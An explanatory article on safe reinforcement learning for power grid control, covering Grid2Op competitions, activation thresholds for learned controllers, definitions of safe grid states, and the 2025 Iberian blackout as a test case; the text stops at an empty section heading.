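# Safe reinforcement learning for critical infrastructure: keeping power grids and similar systems stable and intervening only when needed

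## How a learned controller runs a power grid

Safe reinforcement learning for critical infrastructure draws on machine learning and control engineering. Software learns by trial and error in a simulator to keep a system such as a power grid within its limits, and engineers add simpler safeguards to contain its mistakes. In the usual design, a monitoring module labels each state of the system safe or unsafe. The learned controller acts only in unsafe states, and fixed rules later return the system to a known configuration. Some versions also call a human operator when the controller is likely to fail. Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry electricity from power stations to towns and factories.

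### Lines, substations and overloads

A transmission grid consists of lines and substations, the switchable junctions where lines, generators and consumers meet. Every line has a thermal limit because current heats the metal. The heat is proportional to the square of the current, so 10% more current produces about 21% more heat. A hot line stretches and sags, and if it sags far enough, electricity jumps to the ground in a flashover. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan et al., 2020) gives such a flashover as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Protection equipment therefore disconnects a line that has carried too much current for too long. Researchers track this danger with the line loading, ρ, which is the current on a line divided by the maximum it may carry. A line is overloaded when ρ exceeds 1. The highest loading anywhere on the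 grid is ρ_max.

Power divides among the available paths according to their resistance, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. When one path is lost, the others carry its share.

In an invented example grid, two power stations produce 80 and 70 megawatts (MW, used here as a stand-in for current), and each sends its power over its own line to a shared substation. A short line and a long line, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect the substation to a town that uses 150 MW. The short line has less resistance, so it carries 97 MW and the long one carries 53. If a storm takes out the short line, all 150 MW move to the long line, putting it 50% over its limit. A few minutes later, its protection system disconnects it too, and the town loses power. Engineers call this a cascade. Operators of real grids guard against cascades with N-1 security, a standard that requires the grid to stay within its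 limits after the loss of any single component. Considering only the two lines to the town, the example grid meets that standard only while the town uses 100 MW or less.

Kelly and colleagues rank an operator's remedies for an overload by cost. The cheapest is switching a line in or out, and the next cheapest is splitting a substation. A substation's connections end on metal bars called busbars, and an operator can turn one junction into two by moving some connections to a second busbar. In the little grid, the operator could put the first power station's line and the short town line on one busbar, and the second station's line and the long town line on the other. The short line then carries the first station's 80 MW and the long line carries the second station's 70 MW, with no change to either station's output or to customers' supply.

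Redispatching costs more because the operator orders some generators to produce more than planned and others less, and pays for the change. In the little grid, it would help only if the town had its own power station, since both existing stations feed power in at the same substation. Curtailment caps the output of wind or solar plants. The last resort is load shedding, which means disconnecting customers.

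*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) notes that operators usually favour the costly measures, even though switching costs almost nothing. This is probably partly because there are so many switching options. The simulated grid in the paper's experiments has 118 substations and allows 72,958 different single switching actions. Operators' tools cannot simulate that many in time, so operators rely on experience and a mental picture of the grid. Mathematical optimisation has not solved the problem either. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), describes the full problem as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the grid grows. Many existing methods also work on a single snapshot of the grid, although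 the grid changes all day.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a piece of software, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. At each time step t the agent receives the state s_t of its surroundings. On a grid that means the flow on every line, the output of each generator, the demand at each substation and the present switching, or topology. The agent picks an action a_t, such as splitting a substation or doing nothing, and gets back a number, the reward r, along with the next state. The rule by which it picks is its policy, π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In most grid work a neural network computes it. One run from start to finish, say a simulated week, is an episode. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the average, over many episodes, of the total

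$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T,$$

where r_0 is the reward at the first step, r_T the reward at the last, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of reward affects how often the agent intervenes. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that the organisers of the first grid competition scored every step by the spare room on the lines. The formula works out to 1 − ρ² for each line below its limit and zero for a line at or above it. In the little grid, the two town lines earn (1 − 0.97²) + (1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.78 before the split and (1 − 0.80²) + (1 − 0.70²) = 0.87 after it. A cascade at any point reduced the score for the whole episode to zero. Because extra room raises the score even on a quiet grid, the agent has a reason to keep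 switching when nothing is wrong. Dorfer and colleagues reward the agent for keeping the total loading of the overloaded lines small, and they run it only when the grid is in trouble.

Marot and colleagues found that a simpler agent, which takes whichever action looks best at the moment, tended to get stuck in poor configurations. Once operated, equipment can't be operated again for a few steps, so each action removes options for the steps that follow. Without such rules and the risk of cascading failures, the task would be close to a contextual bandit, a much easier machine-learning problem in which each decision is almost independent of the others.

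The trial and error has to happen in simulation, since nobody can let an untrained agent experiment on a real grid.

### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

In 2019 RTE, the French transmission operator, launched a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). The first edition ran on an older platform, but all later ones have used Grid2Op, a free Python package from RTE. Most of the research on learned switching has also used Grid2Op.

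Grid2Op models decisions that a human operator could take, usually in steps of five minutes. At each step the simulator reads in new production and demand, applies the agent's action, and has a solver compute the power flows. It then simulates the protection equipment, which by default disconnects a line after two steps above its limit and keeps it out for ten. The default settings, defined in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, also let the agent reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step. Individual environments, which are ready-made test grids, change these settings. In l2rpn_wcci_2022, the 2022 competition environment, a line loaded above 200% of its limit disconnects immediately. In l2rpn_idf_2023, the agent may change three substations and three lines per step, one in each area of the grid. These differences make survival figures from different environments hard to compare.

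An episode ends early, with a "game over", if a generator or consumer loses its connection, if the grid falls into separate pieces, or if the flow equations have no solution. Otherwise it runs for a fixed length, which is 2,016 steps (seven days) in l2rpn_wcci_2022. The 2019 scenarios, still available in Grid2Op's *Releases*, each last 8,064 steps (28 days).

The agent observes the current state of the whole grid and can test an action on a forecast before taking it. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ten best teams on each track of the NeurIPS 2020 competition all used such tests. One track also had an opponent, a part of the simulator that imitated faults. At random times, it disconnected lines chosen from among the most heavily loaded.

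The series grew harder in stages. The 2019 grid had 20 lines and one of the 2020 grids had 59, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the design paper for a later edition. The table draws on the survey by van der Sar and colleagues and on Grid2Op's *Available environments*. Most editions have a conference's initials in their names.

| Competition | Substations | Main features |
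|---|---|---|
| 2019, IJCNN | 14 | Switching only, no faults or maintenance |
| 2020, WCCI | 36 | Planned maintenance, about 65,000 switching actions |
| 2020, NeurIPS, robustness track | 36 | Opponent, redispatching |
| 2020, NeurIPS, adaptability track | 118 | Varying shares of renewable energy, redispatching |
| 2021, ICAPS | 36 | Alarms to a human operator |
| 2022, WCCI (repeated in 2023) | 118 | Energy storage, under 3% fossil fuel |
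| 2023, Paris region | 118 | Up to three lines attacked at once, alerts for individual lines |

Grid2Op remains a research testbed, and its developers warn that it has had no test in production use.

### Three problems called stability

The solver behind these environments normally computes a steady flow, the pattern the currents settle into, once per step. It does not simulate the swings in the seconds between steps. This limits what a good result in Grid2Op can mean, because engineers and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "stable".

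*Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues, 2020) defines stability as the ability of a power system to return to an operating equilibrium after a disturbance, with practically the whole system intact. It sorts stability into five classes: rotor angle, voltage, frequency, resonance and converter-driven. The learned switching controllers mostly deal with line overload, which is not one of these classes.

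Overloads develop over minutes because metal takes time to heat up. Under Grid2Op's default rule, the agent has two steps, or ten minutes, to remedy one. Dorfer and colleagues estimate that operators of real grids have between a few minutes and several hours.

The voltage at every substation has to stay between roughly 90% and 110% of its nominal value. Hatziargyriou and colleagues distinguish short-term voltage instability, which develops over several seconds, from long-term instability, which can take several minutes. In the typical short-term case, a short circuit slows down large electric motors. The motors then draw more current, which lowers the voltage further until they stall. In the long-term case, transformers and thermostats restore customers' consumption after an outage to more than the weakened grid can deliver.

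A controller that decides every five minutes is too slow to stabilise a grid's frequency, so automatic systems that respond within seconds do this instead. Alternating current in Europe runs at 50 cycles per second, and the frequency drops whenever demand exceeds production. A deviation of about 2 cycles per second will probably bring down the whole grid, according to Kelly and colleagues. European rules require the first automatic defence, primary frequency control, to start within 2 seconds and reach full strength within 30, as the German university FAU (2025) notes in an analysis of the blackout in Spain and Portugal. In the L2RPN competitions, the simulator, rather than the agent, manages both voltage and the balance of production and demand.

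The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows that training a controller in the Grid2Op simulator leaves out fast voltage changes. The official investigation, summarised in *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that oscillations and gaps in voltage control, among other factors, led to rapid voltage rises and successive generator disconnections. According to the chronology in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation had been lost by 12:33:18, and about three seconds later Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding could not stop the collapse, because the voltage was too high. Those last seconds were much shorter than one Grid2Op step, so a controller trained there could at best have helped beforehand. Even then, it would normally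 have monitored line loading, which does not measure voltage.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the small grid with its two town lines has a learned controller of this kind. Its designer has set two thresholds, whose values are invented for this example. The controller activates when line loading rises above the activation threshold of 0.95. When loading falls below the revert threshold of 0.60, the grid returns to its reference topology, in which everything at a substation is connected together.

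The first module in the loop is the stability observer, which monitors the grid's state and labels it safe or unsafe. Dorfer and colleagues call theirs the Grid State Observer, and it compares ρ_max with a threshold of 98%. The term has a different meaning in control theory, where an observer is usually an algorithm that estimates hidden quantities from the available measurements.

At 17:00 the town uses 139 MW and the short line is at 90%. The observer labels the state safe, so the learned controller does not run and nothing on the grid changes. Most steps are like this. In the 2019 competition's scenarios, Marot and colleagues saw overloads about 3% of the time on the lines with the least spare capacity when nobody intervened. Rare problems can still make the grid fail. On the harder 2022 grid, an agent that never acted kept the grid running for only 19% of the test period on average.

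At 17:05 demand reaches 150 MW and loading on the short line reaches 97%. The label changes to unsafe, and the learned controller receives the full state of the grid. Its policy ranks the actions, the software tests the leading candidates in a quick simulation, and splitting the substation gives the best result. If no candidate had reduced the loading, a version with an alarm would have called the operator. After the split, the town lines carry 80 and 70 MW by 17:10. Without it, a further rise in demand to 160 MW would have pushed the short line to 103% and, two steps later, set off the cascade.

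The observer now labels the state safe, but the split leaves each power station connected by a single path. If the short line fails, the first station loses its connection, which ends the episode in Grid2Op. Rejoining the busbars straight away would only put the short line back at 97%, so the grid stays split through the evening peak.

By 22:00 the town uses 90 MW, the two stations produce 50 and 40 MW, and ρ_max has fallen to 0.50. That is below the revert threshold, so a fixed rule that involves no learning rejoins the busbars. The flows settle at 58 MW on the short line and 32 MW on the long one. If either line now failed, the other could carry the whole 90 MW.

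## Deciding which states count as safe

At 17:00 in the example above, the stability observer labelled the grid safe with its short line at 90%. If that line had failed, all 139 MW would have moved to the long line, which can carry only 100 MW. The observer had applied its rule correctly, but the rule covered only the line loadings at that moment. Designers can choose stricter rules, and the choice affects how often the learned controller runs and which dangers it misses.

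### From present loadings to the loss of a line

The weakest definition is a threshold on present loadings. A state s is safe if

$$\rho_l(s) \le \tau \quad \text{for every line } l,$$

with τ at 1 or a little below. This takes only measurements, with no forecast and no model of the grid.

For example, two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, might feed a town that uses 120 MW. Each line carries 60 MW, so ρ_max is 0.60, well below the limit. If one line fails, the other carries all 120 MW, which is 120% of its limit. Under Grid2Op's default rule, the protection system disconnects the overloaded line ten minutes later, and the town loses power.

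N-1 security rules this state out. If s^(−c) is the state right after the loss of component c, then s is N-1 secure when

$$\rho_l(s^{-c}) \le 1 \quad \text{for every component } c \text{ and every remaining line } l.$$

When line c is lost, engineers can estimate the new flow on line l as f_l + d_lc · f_c, where f_l and f_c are the flows on the two lines before the loss and d_lc is the share of line c's flow that moves to line l. In the example that share is 1, which gives 60 + 60 = 120 MW. With n identical lines in parallel, losing one multiplies the loading on the others by n/(n−1). The highest N-1 secure loading is therefore 50% for two lines, 67% for three and 75% for four. No single loading threshold can replace an N-1 check across a whole grid, because the highest secure loading depends on how many other paths the power can take.

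Operators also apply the test to generators and transformers, and to voltages as well as currents. Control rooms automate it as real-time contingency analysis. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) points out that this analysis computes one steady power flow for each possible loss, so it omits what happens before the grid settles. It also doesn't show whether the grid can cope with the next hour's demand.

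### States the system can stay in

Suppose one of the two lines is out for maintenance and the other carries 90 MW. According to the forecast, demand will rise by 5 MW every five minutes until it reaches 115 MW. The town's reserve power station can supply 30 MW, but only twenty minutes after the operator orders it to start. Even if the operator gives the order now, the line will carry 95 MW after five minutes, 100 after ten and 105 after fifteen, while the station is still warming up. The grid is within its limits now, but it will exceed one within fifteen minutes unless the operator disconnects customers.

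Five minutes earlier, at 85 MW, an order could still have kept the line safe. The flow would have climbed to exactly 100 MW fifteen minutes after the order. Five minutes later, the station would have brought it down to 75 MW, and it would never again have exceeded 85 MW.

Control theory has a name for the states that still have a way out. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, describe a system by the rule x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), where x is the state, u the control action and w a disturbance. With disturbances left out, a set R of states within the physical limits is a control invariant set if

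$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ there is an allowed action } u \text{ with } f(x,u) \in R.$$

A system that starts in R can therefore stay there forever. In the robust version, the system must be able to stay in the set under every disturbance from a known, bounded range.

The state at 90 MW belongs to such a set if an order was given five minutes ago, but not if no order has been given, even though the line loadings are identical. An observer that uses this definition therefore needs the forecast and the status of the power station as well as the line loadings.

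The designer also has to decide which disturbances to include. If any line may fail at any step, no state of the two-line grid is robustly invariant, because the second line can always fail after the first. A usable definition has to rule out some failures, for example by assuming that the second line won't fail until crews have repaired the first.

The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, so every system has a largest one. As Bo and colleagues note, once the state is outside the largest set, no action can bring it back. The edge of that set exactly separates states where the system can stay within its limits from states where it cannot avoid breaking one.

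Designers can rarely compute the largest set. They usually compute a smaller one around a simple, trusted fallback controller and then look for further states from which that controller can get back. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, makes this precise. From the state in question, the learned controller takes one action and the fallback controller takes over for up to N steps. The state is recoverable if

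$$x_t \in X_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,N \quad \text{and} \quad x_{t'} \in X_{\text{inv}} \text{ for some } t' \le N,$$

where X_safe contains the states within all limits and X_inv is the computed invariant set. In other words, the system gets home without breaking a limit on the way.

Recoverability is a looser test than membership in the computed set and can admit many more states, but it is stricter than checking only present limits. Without disturbances, every state along a successful recovery path has an action that leads to the next state, so the whole path lies inside the largest invariant set.

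When disturbances are random, a designer can only require recovery with high probability. Goodall calls a state ε-recoverable if the chance of recovery is at least 1 − ε. The risk allowed at each step adds up over an episode, so keeping the total below 1% over a seven-day episode of 2,016 steps limits each step to about 0.01/2,016, or five in a million. The guarantee also assumes that the fallback controller keeps the system inside X_inv once it is there. Shields, which replace dangerous actions before they take effect, build on this definition of recoverability.

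### The control room's operating states

Grid operators have long used more than two labels for the state of a grid. In 1967 the engineer Tomas Dy Liacco divided grid operation into preventive (normal), emergency and restorative states. Lester Fink and Kjell Carlsen extended the scheme in 1978 with an alert state, in which the grid is within its limits but has lost its security margin, and an "in extremis" state, in which it is breaking apart. They sorted the states by whether all components are within their limits and whether all customers have power.

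The last two columns of the table show how a safe/unsafe label applies to these states, assuming that any broken limit is a line's thermal limit.

| State | Within limits now | Within limits after any single loss | All customers supplied | Label from present loadings | Label from N-1 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Alert | Yes | No | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
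| Emergency | No | No | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| In extremis | No | No | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Restorative | Yes | Varies | No | Safe | Varies |

The two definitions differ mainly in how they classify the alert state, which includes the case of the two lines at 60%. The Grid State Observer of Dorfer and colleagues uses a threshold of 98%, so it treats almost all alert states as safe and activates the learned controller just before an emergency.

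In the restorative state after a blackout, every line's loading is zero, so a loading monitor labels the grid safe. This never matters in Grid2Op, where the episode ends as soon as a customer loses supply. On a real grid, the observer would need a separate check for disconnected customers.

### The Iberian blackout as a test case

A controller that acts every five minutes would have had time to respond in the half-hour before the blackout of 28 April 2025, so that period is a fair test of which grid states would have counted as unsafe under each definition.

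Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, describes strong oscillations in voltages and power flows at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators followed an agreed protocol: they reconnected lines, cut exports to France and Portugal, and set the direct-current link with France to constant power. The oscillations died down, but the voltage began to rise.

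The cause of the rise was reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing any net work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Every line both absorbs and produces some, and the equations in Albustami and Taha reduce to roughly

$$Q_{\text{absorbed}} \approx X I^2 - B V^2,$$

where I is the current, V the voltage, and X and B are constants of the line. If the current halves, the first term falls to a quarter and the second stays the same. A lightly loaded line therefore feeds reactive power into the grid and pushes the voltage up.

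ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the final report, lists lower line loading among the causes, and its simplified diagram of causes shows no line overload. Henry's *Iberian Peninsula Blackout Report* also describes the grid as lightly loaded before the blackout. A monitor that tracked only ρ_max would almost certainly have labelled the grid safe until the final seconds. A controller rewarded for spare line capacity would probably have received more reward as the danger grew.

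Adding a voltage limit to the monitor would not have helped much. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV network, while Portugal allowed 420. Red Eléctrica found that at 12:30 frequency was normal and voltages were rising but within the Spanish limits. At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada that was carrying 355 MW from power plants. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the voltage on the transmission side as 417.9 kV, below even the Portuguese limit. The excess was probably on the plants' side of the transformer, where grid operators do not normally measure voltage.

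The plants behind that transformer had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage on the rest of the grid. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected in the province of Badajoz, where the last voltage readings were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV. Another 928 MW followed within two seconds.

Europe's official scale for grid incidents was no more sensitive. The oscillations met none of its criteria, according to an extract from the final report reposted by the blog Gruizlegal (2026). Voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only violations longer than 30 seconds.

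Some engineers dispute that the voltages were normal beforehand. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, states that voltages at several places had entered the emergency range that morning. Red Eléctrica also has a stake in the matter. Part of the disagreement may be about which limit applies, since most European systems use 420 kV. EPRI also says the voltage had become far too sensitive. This point holds under either limit, since a limit on voltage level does not measure sensitivity. The voltage reacted strongly to changes in generation, to exports and to the operators' own switching, and in places it rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

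The N-1 test gave no warning either. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid had been N-1 secure in all the operators' coordination calculations that morning. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued in its announcement that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", and its full report counts the failures up to N-12. That count makes the criterion's failure look more excusable than it was, because many of the failures were not independent. Plants disconnected because earlier disconnections had raised the voltage, which a steady-state calculation cannot show if it assumes that all the other plants stay connected.

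Albustami and Taha tried a version of the N-1 test that predicts which plants will disconnect after each possible event, by computing the voltage at every plant's overvoltage relay over the next second or two. They applied it to a simulated 2,000-node grid that reproduces the mechanism behind the Iberian blackout, in a stressed state where nothing disconnects on its own. Full simulation showed that 33 of 74 single events would set off further disconnections, including the loss of any one of 20 of the 26 plants. The method flagged all 33, along with 11 harmless events. These results show that a grid can pass a conventional N-1 test and still be one failure away from a cascade. They do not prove that operators would have had a timely warning of the blackout, because Albustami and Taha designed the method with that event in mind and their model differs from the real grid in several ways.

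Recoverability depends on how fast the remedies work, and in Spain they were slow. After the second oscillation, Red Eléctrica decided to start a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half and would not have been ready until 14:00. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, were available sooner, but staff had to switch them by hand, and ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The grid had become unrecoverable by manual remedies alone before the transmission voltages exceeded Spain's limit, much like the single line at 90 MW with its power station still cold.

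### What strict definitions cost

Stricter definitions of a safe state reduce how much of the grid's capacity can be used. Two 100 MW lines can together carry 200 MW under a loading threshold of 1, but only 100 MW under N-1 security. A town that needs more than 100 MW must then build a third line, run a local power station or accept the risk.

They also require more interventions. Under an N-1 label, the small grid with the short and long lines counts as unsafe for the whole evening peak. The learned controller would stay active for hours without finding a switching action that helps, because there is no third path. Unnecessary actions also carry risks. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage in Spain that morning and warned that so many can impair operators' understanding of the situation.

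Fast remedies can recover some of the lost capacity. If the town with two identical lines had a battery that could supply 20 MW within ten minutes, it would survive losing one line when both were at 60% loading, because the remaining line would return to 100% before the protection system disconnected it. A designer who sets the limit at disconnection, rather than at 100% loading, could call that state recoverable, but only if the battery worked when needed.

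Good data also becomes more important. Albustami and Taha tested their method on 185 events in four smaller simulated grids. With exact voltages at the relays, it certified 122 events as harmless, and none of those caused a further disconnection. When they replaced the relay voltages with estimates from each plant's measured output and transformer setting, it certified only 61. Without the output measurements, it certified none. The method certified fewer events because it had worse data for ruling out danger, not because the grids had become more dangerous.

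Computation is the hardest limit for large grids. Checking a threshold only requires finding the highest loading. An N-1 test on a grid with 200 lines requires 200 power flows for the lines alone, and testing every pair of line losses requires 19,900. Albustami and Taha needed 220 seconds on one processor core to screen their 74 events on the 2,000-node grid, and full simulation took more than 20 times as long.

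Invariant sets are far harder to compute. The standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, determines for each state whether some action can keep the system within its limits under the worst disturbance. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Goodall notes. With ten values per variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations, while one voltage for each of 118 substations gives 10^118. Switching makes the calculation harder still, because each topology changes the function f it uses.

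Researchers therefore approximate the set of safe states. Bo and colleagues assume the set is already known and describe it with flat boundaries, Ax ≤ b, which a computer can check quickly. Goodall computes a set around a linear fallback controller and adds recoverable states as they come up. Lyapunov and barrier functions describe a safe region with a single formula. Bo and colleagues demonstrated their approach on a simulated chemical reactor, and Goodall used simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. These systems have far fewer variables than a transmission grid.

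## Watching the system and deciding when to act

Almost every learned grid controller relies on a simple threshold on line loadings, because a computer can check it instantly on a grid of any size. The stability observer repeats the same few operations at every step:

1. Read the loading of every line and take the highest, ρ_max.
2. Compare ρ_max with the activation threshold, ρ_act.
3. If ρ_max is at or below ρ_act, skip the learned controller. Either nothing changes or a fixed rule moves the grid back towards its reference topology.
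4. If ρ_max is above ρ_act, pass the full state to the learned controller and carry out the action it picks.

The designer chooses only one number, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 more than doubled the time one simulated grid kept running.

### From a warning flag to the Grid State Observer

The threshold goes back to the agent that won the 2019 competition. *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (Lan, Duan and colleagues, 2019) points out that a trained agent will not find a good action in every state, and that one bad switching action can do harm for a long time. The software therefore simulated doing nothing at every step and raised a "warning flag" if any line exceeded a threshold in the simulation. The agent proposed its highest-scoring actions only when the flag was raised. The software simulated those as well and carried out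 the best one.

The tests covered 200 simulated days on a 14-substation grid. The grid failed on 91 days when nobody acted, and on 7 with the learned agent but no flag. With the flag, it failed on at most 2 days at each of six thresholds between 0.85 and 0.975. The score, which rewards spare line capacity, was highest at 0.925 and 0.95 and about 5% lower at 0.85. The two failures at 0.975 might suggest that this threshold is too late to act, but two days in 200 are weak evidence. The flag mechanism also made the software simulate more candidate actions, so the comparison with the flagless agent doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

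Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report in *Learning to Run Power Networks* that every later solution in the competition series used such a threshold. Van der Sar and colleagues found values from 0.6 to 1.0 in the literature, with an average of 0.93. Designers tend to set it higher on larger grids, averaging 0.90 for 14 substations and 0.96 for 118.

Dorfer and colleagues put the check in a separate module, the Grid State Observer. They skip the learned agent in safe states because it is usually not needed there and its actions can raise operating costs. Since the module is separate, a designer can replace the loading threshold with another test, such as a contingency analysis, without rebuilding the agent.

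### What skipping changes in the learning problem

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the next decision comes one step later. With skipping, the next decision may come five minutes or five days later, depending partly on the agent's action, which makes the problem a semi-Markov decision process. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2021) used this model in *Winning the L2RPN Challenge*, which describes the agent that won the 2020 WCCI competition.

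Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, follow the same approach and write out the mathematics. Let t_m be the step at which the observer activates the agent for the m-th time, and let k_m be the number of steps until the next activation or the end of the episode. The reward for that decision is the discounted sum of everything earned in between:

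$$R_m = \sum_{j=0}^{k_m-1} \gamma^{j}\, r_{t_m+j}.$$

The total from that decision onwards is

$$G_m = R_m + \gamma^{k_m} G_{m+1},$$

with G_m = R_m if the episode ends before another activation. While the grid stays in danger, k_m is 1 and the formula is the ordinary one.

If an agent acts only when the grid is in danger, its training should still count the rewards from the steps it skips. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step survived and a week-long episode has 2,016 steps. One controller splits a substation at the first step and never has to act again, while another makes small repairs and has to act 100 times. Both keep the grid running all week. If training counted only the rewards at the steps where the agent acts, the first would earn 1 and the second 100, so the agent would learn to keep the grid close to danger. Adding the skipped rewards gives both controllers a total of 2,016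 before discounting.

Discounting should also account for every skipped step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, a reward 200 steps away should be weighted by 0.99^200, or about 0.13. An algorithm that treated the 200 skipped steps as one would weight it by 0.99, more than seven times the correct weight.

Skipping also yields less training data from each simulated day, since the agent learns only from the steps where it acts. Van der Sar and colleagues note that some designers therefore train with a lower threshold than they use afterwards. This produces more decisions per episode, but the agent then has to learn to leave a healthy grid alone, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

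Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) ran the best direct test of skipping in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark they built on Grid2Op with grid operators. They trained standard algorithms with and without a rule that keeps the agent idle below 95% loading. On the 14-substation grid, the rule raised the average share of a month survived from 0.07 to 0.86 for DQN, which learns a value for each action, and from 0.74 to 0.99 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. These are survival rates during training, and each run had a limit of 48 hours.

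On a 118-substation grid with batteries and random line faults, the same rule raised survival only from 0.07 to 0.19 for DQN and from 0.04 to 0.18 for PPO. Not acting while the grid is stable avoids many mistakes, but the agent still has to find a good action when something goes wrong, which is much harder on a large grid.

### How high to set the threshold

Van der Sar and colleagues varied only the activation threshold. They trained PPO agents on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid at four thresholds, with five random seeds per threshold, then tested every agent at all four thresholds on held-out scenarios. Each agent could choose among 133 switching actions. No simulation checked its choice, and no rule returned the grid to its reference topology. The table gives the average number of steps survived without an opponent.

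| Threshold in the test | Trained at 0.80 | Trained at 0.90 | Trained at 0.95 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 44.95% | 26.80% | 19.05% | 17.82% |
| 0.90 | 74.66% | 68.44% | 66.69% | 57.98% |
| 0.95 | 78.62% | 85.21% | 87.31% | 87.33% |
| 0.99 | 75.55% | 84.86% | 95.80% | 97.07% |

Agents trained and tested at 0.80 survived 44.95% of the period, compared with 87.31% at 0.95 and 97.07% at 0.99. When an opponent was disconnecting lines, the best agent also used 0.99, but no agent survived much more than 7% of the period.

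Much of the harm at the 0.80 threshold came from acting too often during the test rather than from poor training. When van der Sar and colleagues activated the agents trained at 0.80 only above 0.95, with no retraining, their result rose from 44.95% to 78.62%. In an extra experiment that gave every agent the same training time, the agents at 0.80 still did not catch up.

Other measurements suggest why. Agents trained and tested at 0.80 used about 77 different actions, and about 18 of the 20 lines became overloaded at some point. At 0.99, the agents used 14 actions, and about 7 lines became overloaded. When nobody acted, only 4 did, although those runs were shorter. The agents at 0.80 were probably causing many of the overloads themselves. At 80% loading there is usually nothing to fix, so acting can help little and can push current onto other lines. Without a rule to undo it, each change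 stayed in place until the agent happened to reverse it.

Lowering the threshold of a trained controller as a precaution can therefore make it perform much worse. Agents trained with a threshold of 0.99 survived 97.07% of the period at that setting but only 17.82% at 0.80, less than the 20.90% for doing nothing. They had rarely encountered a grid at 80% loading during training, so they had not learned how to act there.

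How much an agent loses by acting early probably depends on whether anything checks its actions first. Lan and colleagues' agent simulated candidate actions before acting, and at a threshold of 0.85 it lost only a little of its score and did not fail on any of the 200 days. Their scenarios were much shorter, though, so the effects of bad switching had less time to accumulate.

Van der Sar and colleagues expect results to worsen with thresholds above 1.0, but they did not test any. With such a threshold, the line is already overloaded when the agent is first activated, and the protection system is counting down to disconnecting it. If the threshold were 1.05, a line could stay at 103% until it was disconnected and never activate the agent.

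The high threshold works because overloads give the controller time. If loading can rise by g per step and a remedy takes d steps to work, the line stays within its limit only if

$$\rho_{\text{act}} \le 1 - d\,g.$$

The bound is d·g rather than (d − 1)·g because the loading can rise almost g past the threshold between two readings. In Grid2Op, switching takes effect within one step, and a line can normally stay overloaded for two steps before it disconnects. Because of those two steps, a threshold of 0.99 can be harmless even where the formula gives a lower one.

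The controller must be activated earlier when remedies take longer to work. In the maintenance example, the reserve power station took twenty minutes, or four steps, to deliver power, while loading rose by 5 percentage points per step. The formula therefore gives a threshold of at most 0.80. With a threshold of 0.99, the observer would have activated the controller when only load shedding could still keep the line within its limit.

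Faster dynamics cause the same problem on a shorter timescale. EPRI reported that the voltage in some places rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds before the Iberian blackout. If a remedy took 30 seconds to work and the limit was 435 kV, the observer would have had to act at 420 kV or below and read the voltage every few seconds. With readings every five minutes, the whole rise could happen between two readings, whatever the threshold. The result for line loading on a small simulated grid therefore does not justify waiting until voltage or frequency reaches 99% of its limit.

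### Present loadings, forecasts and contingencies

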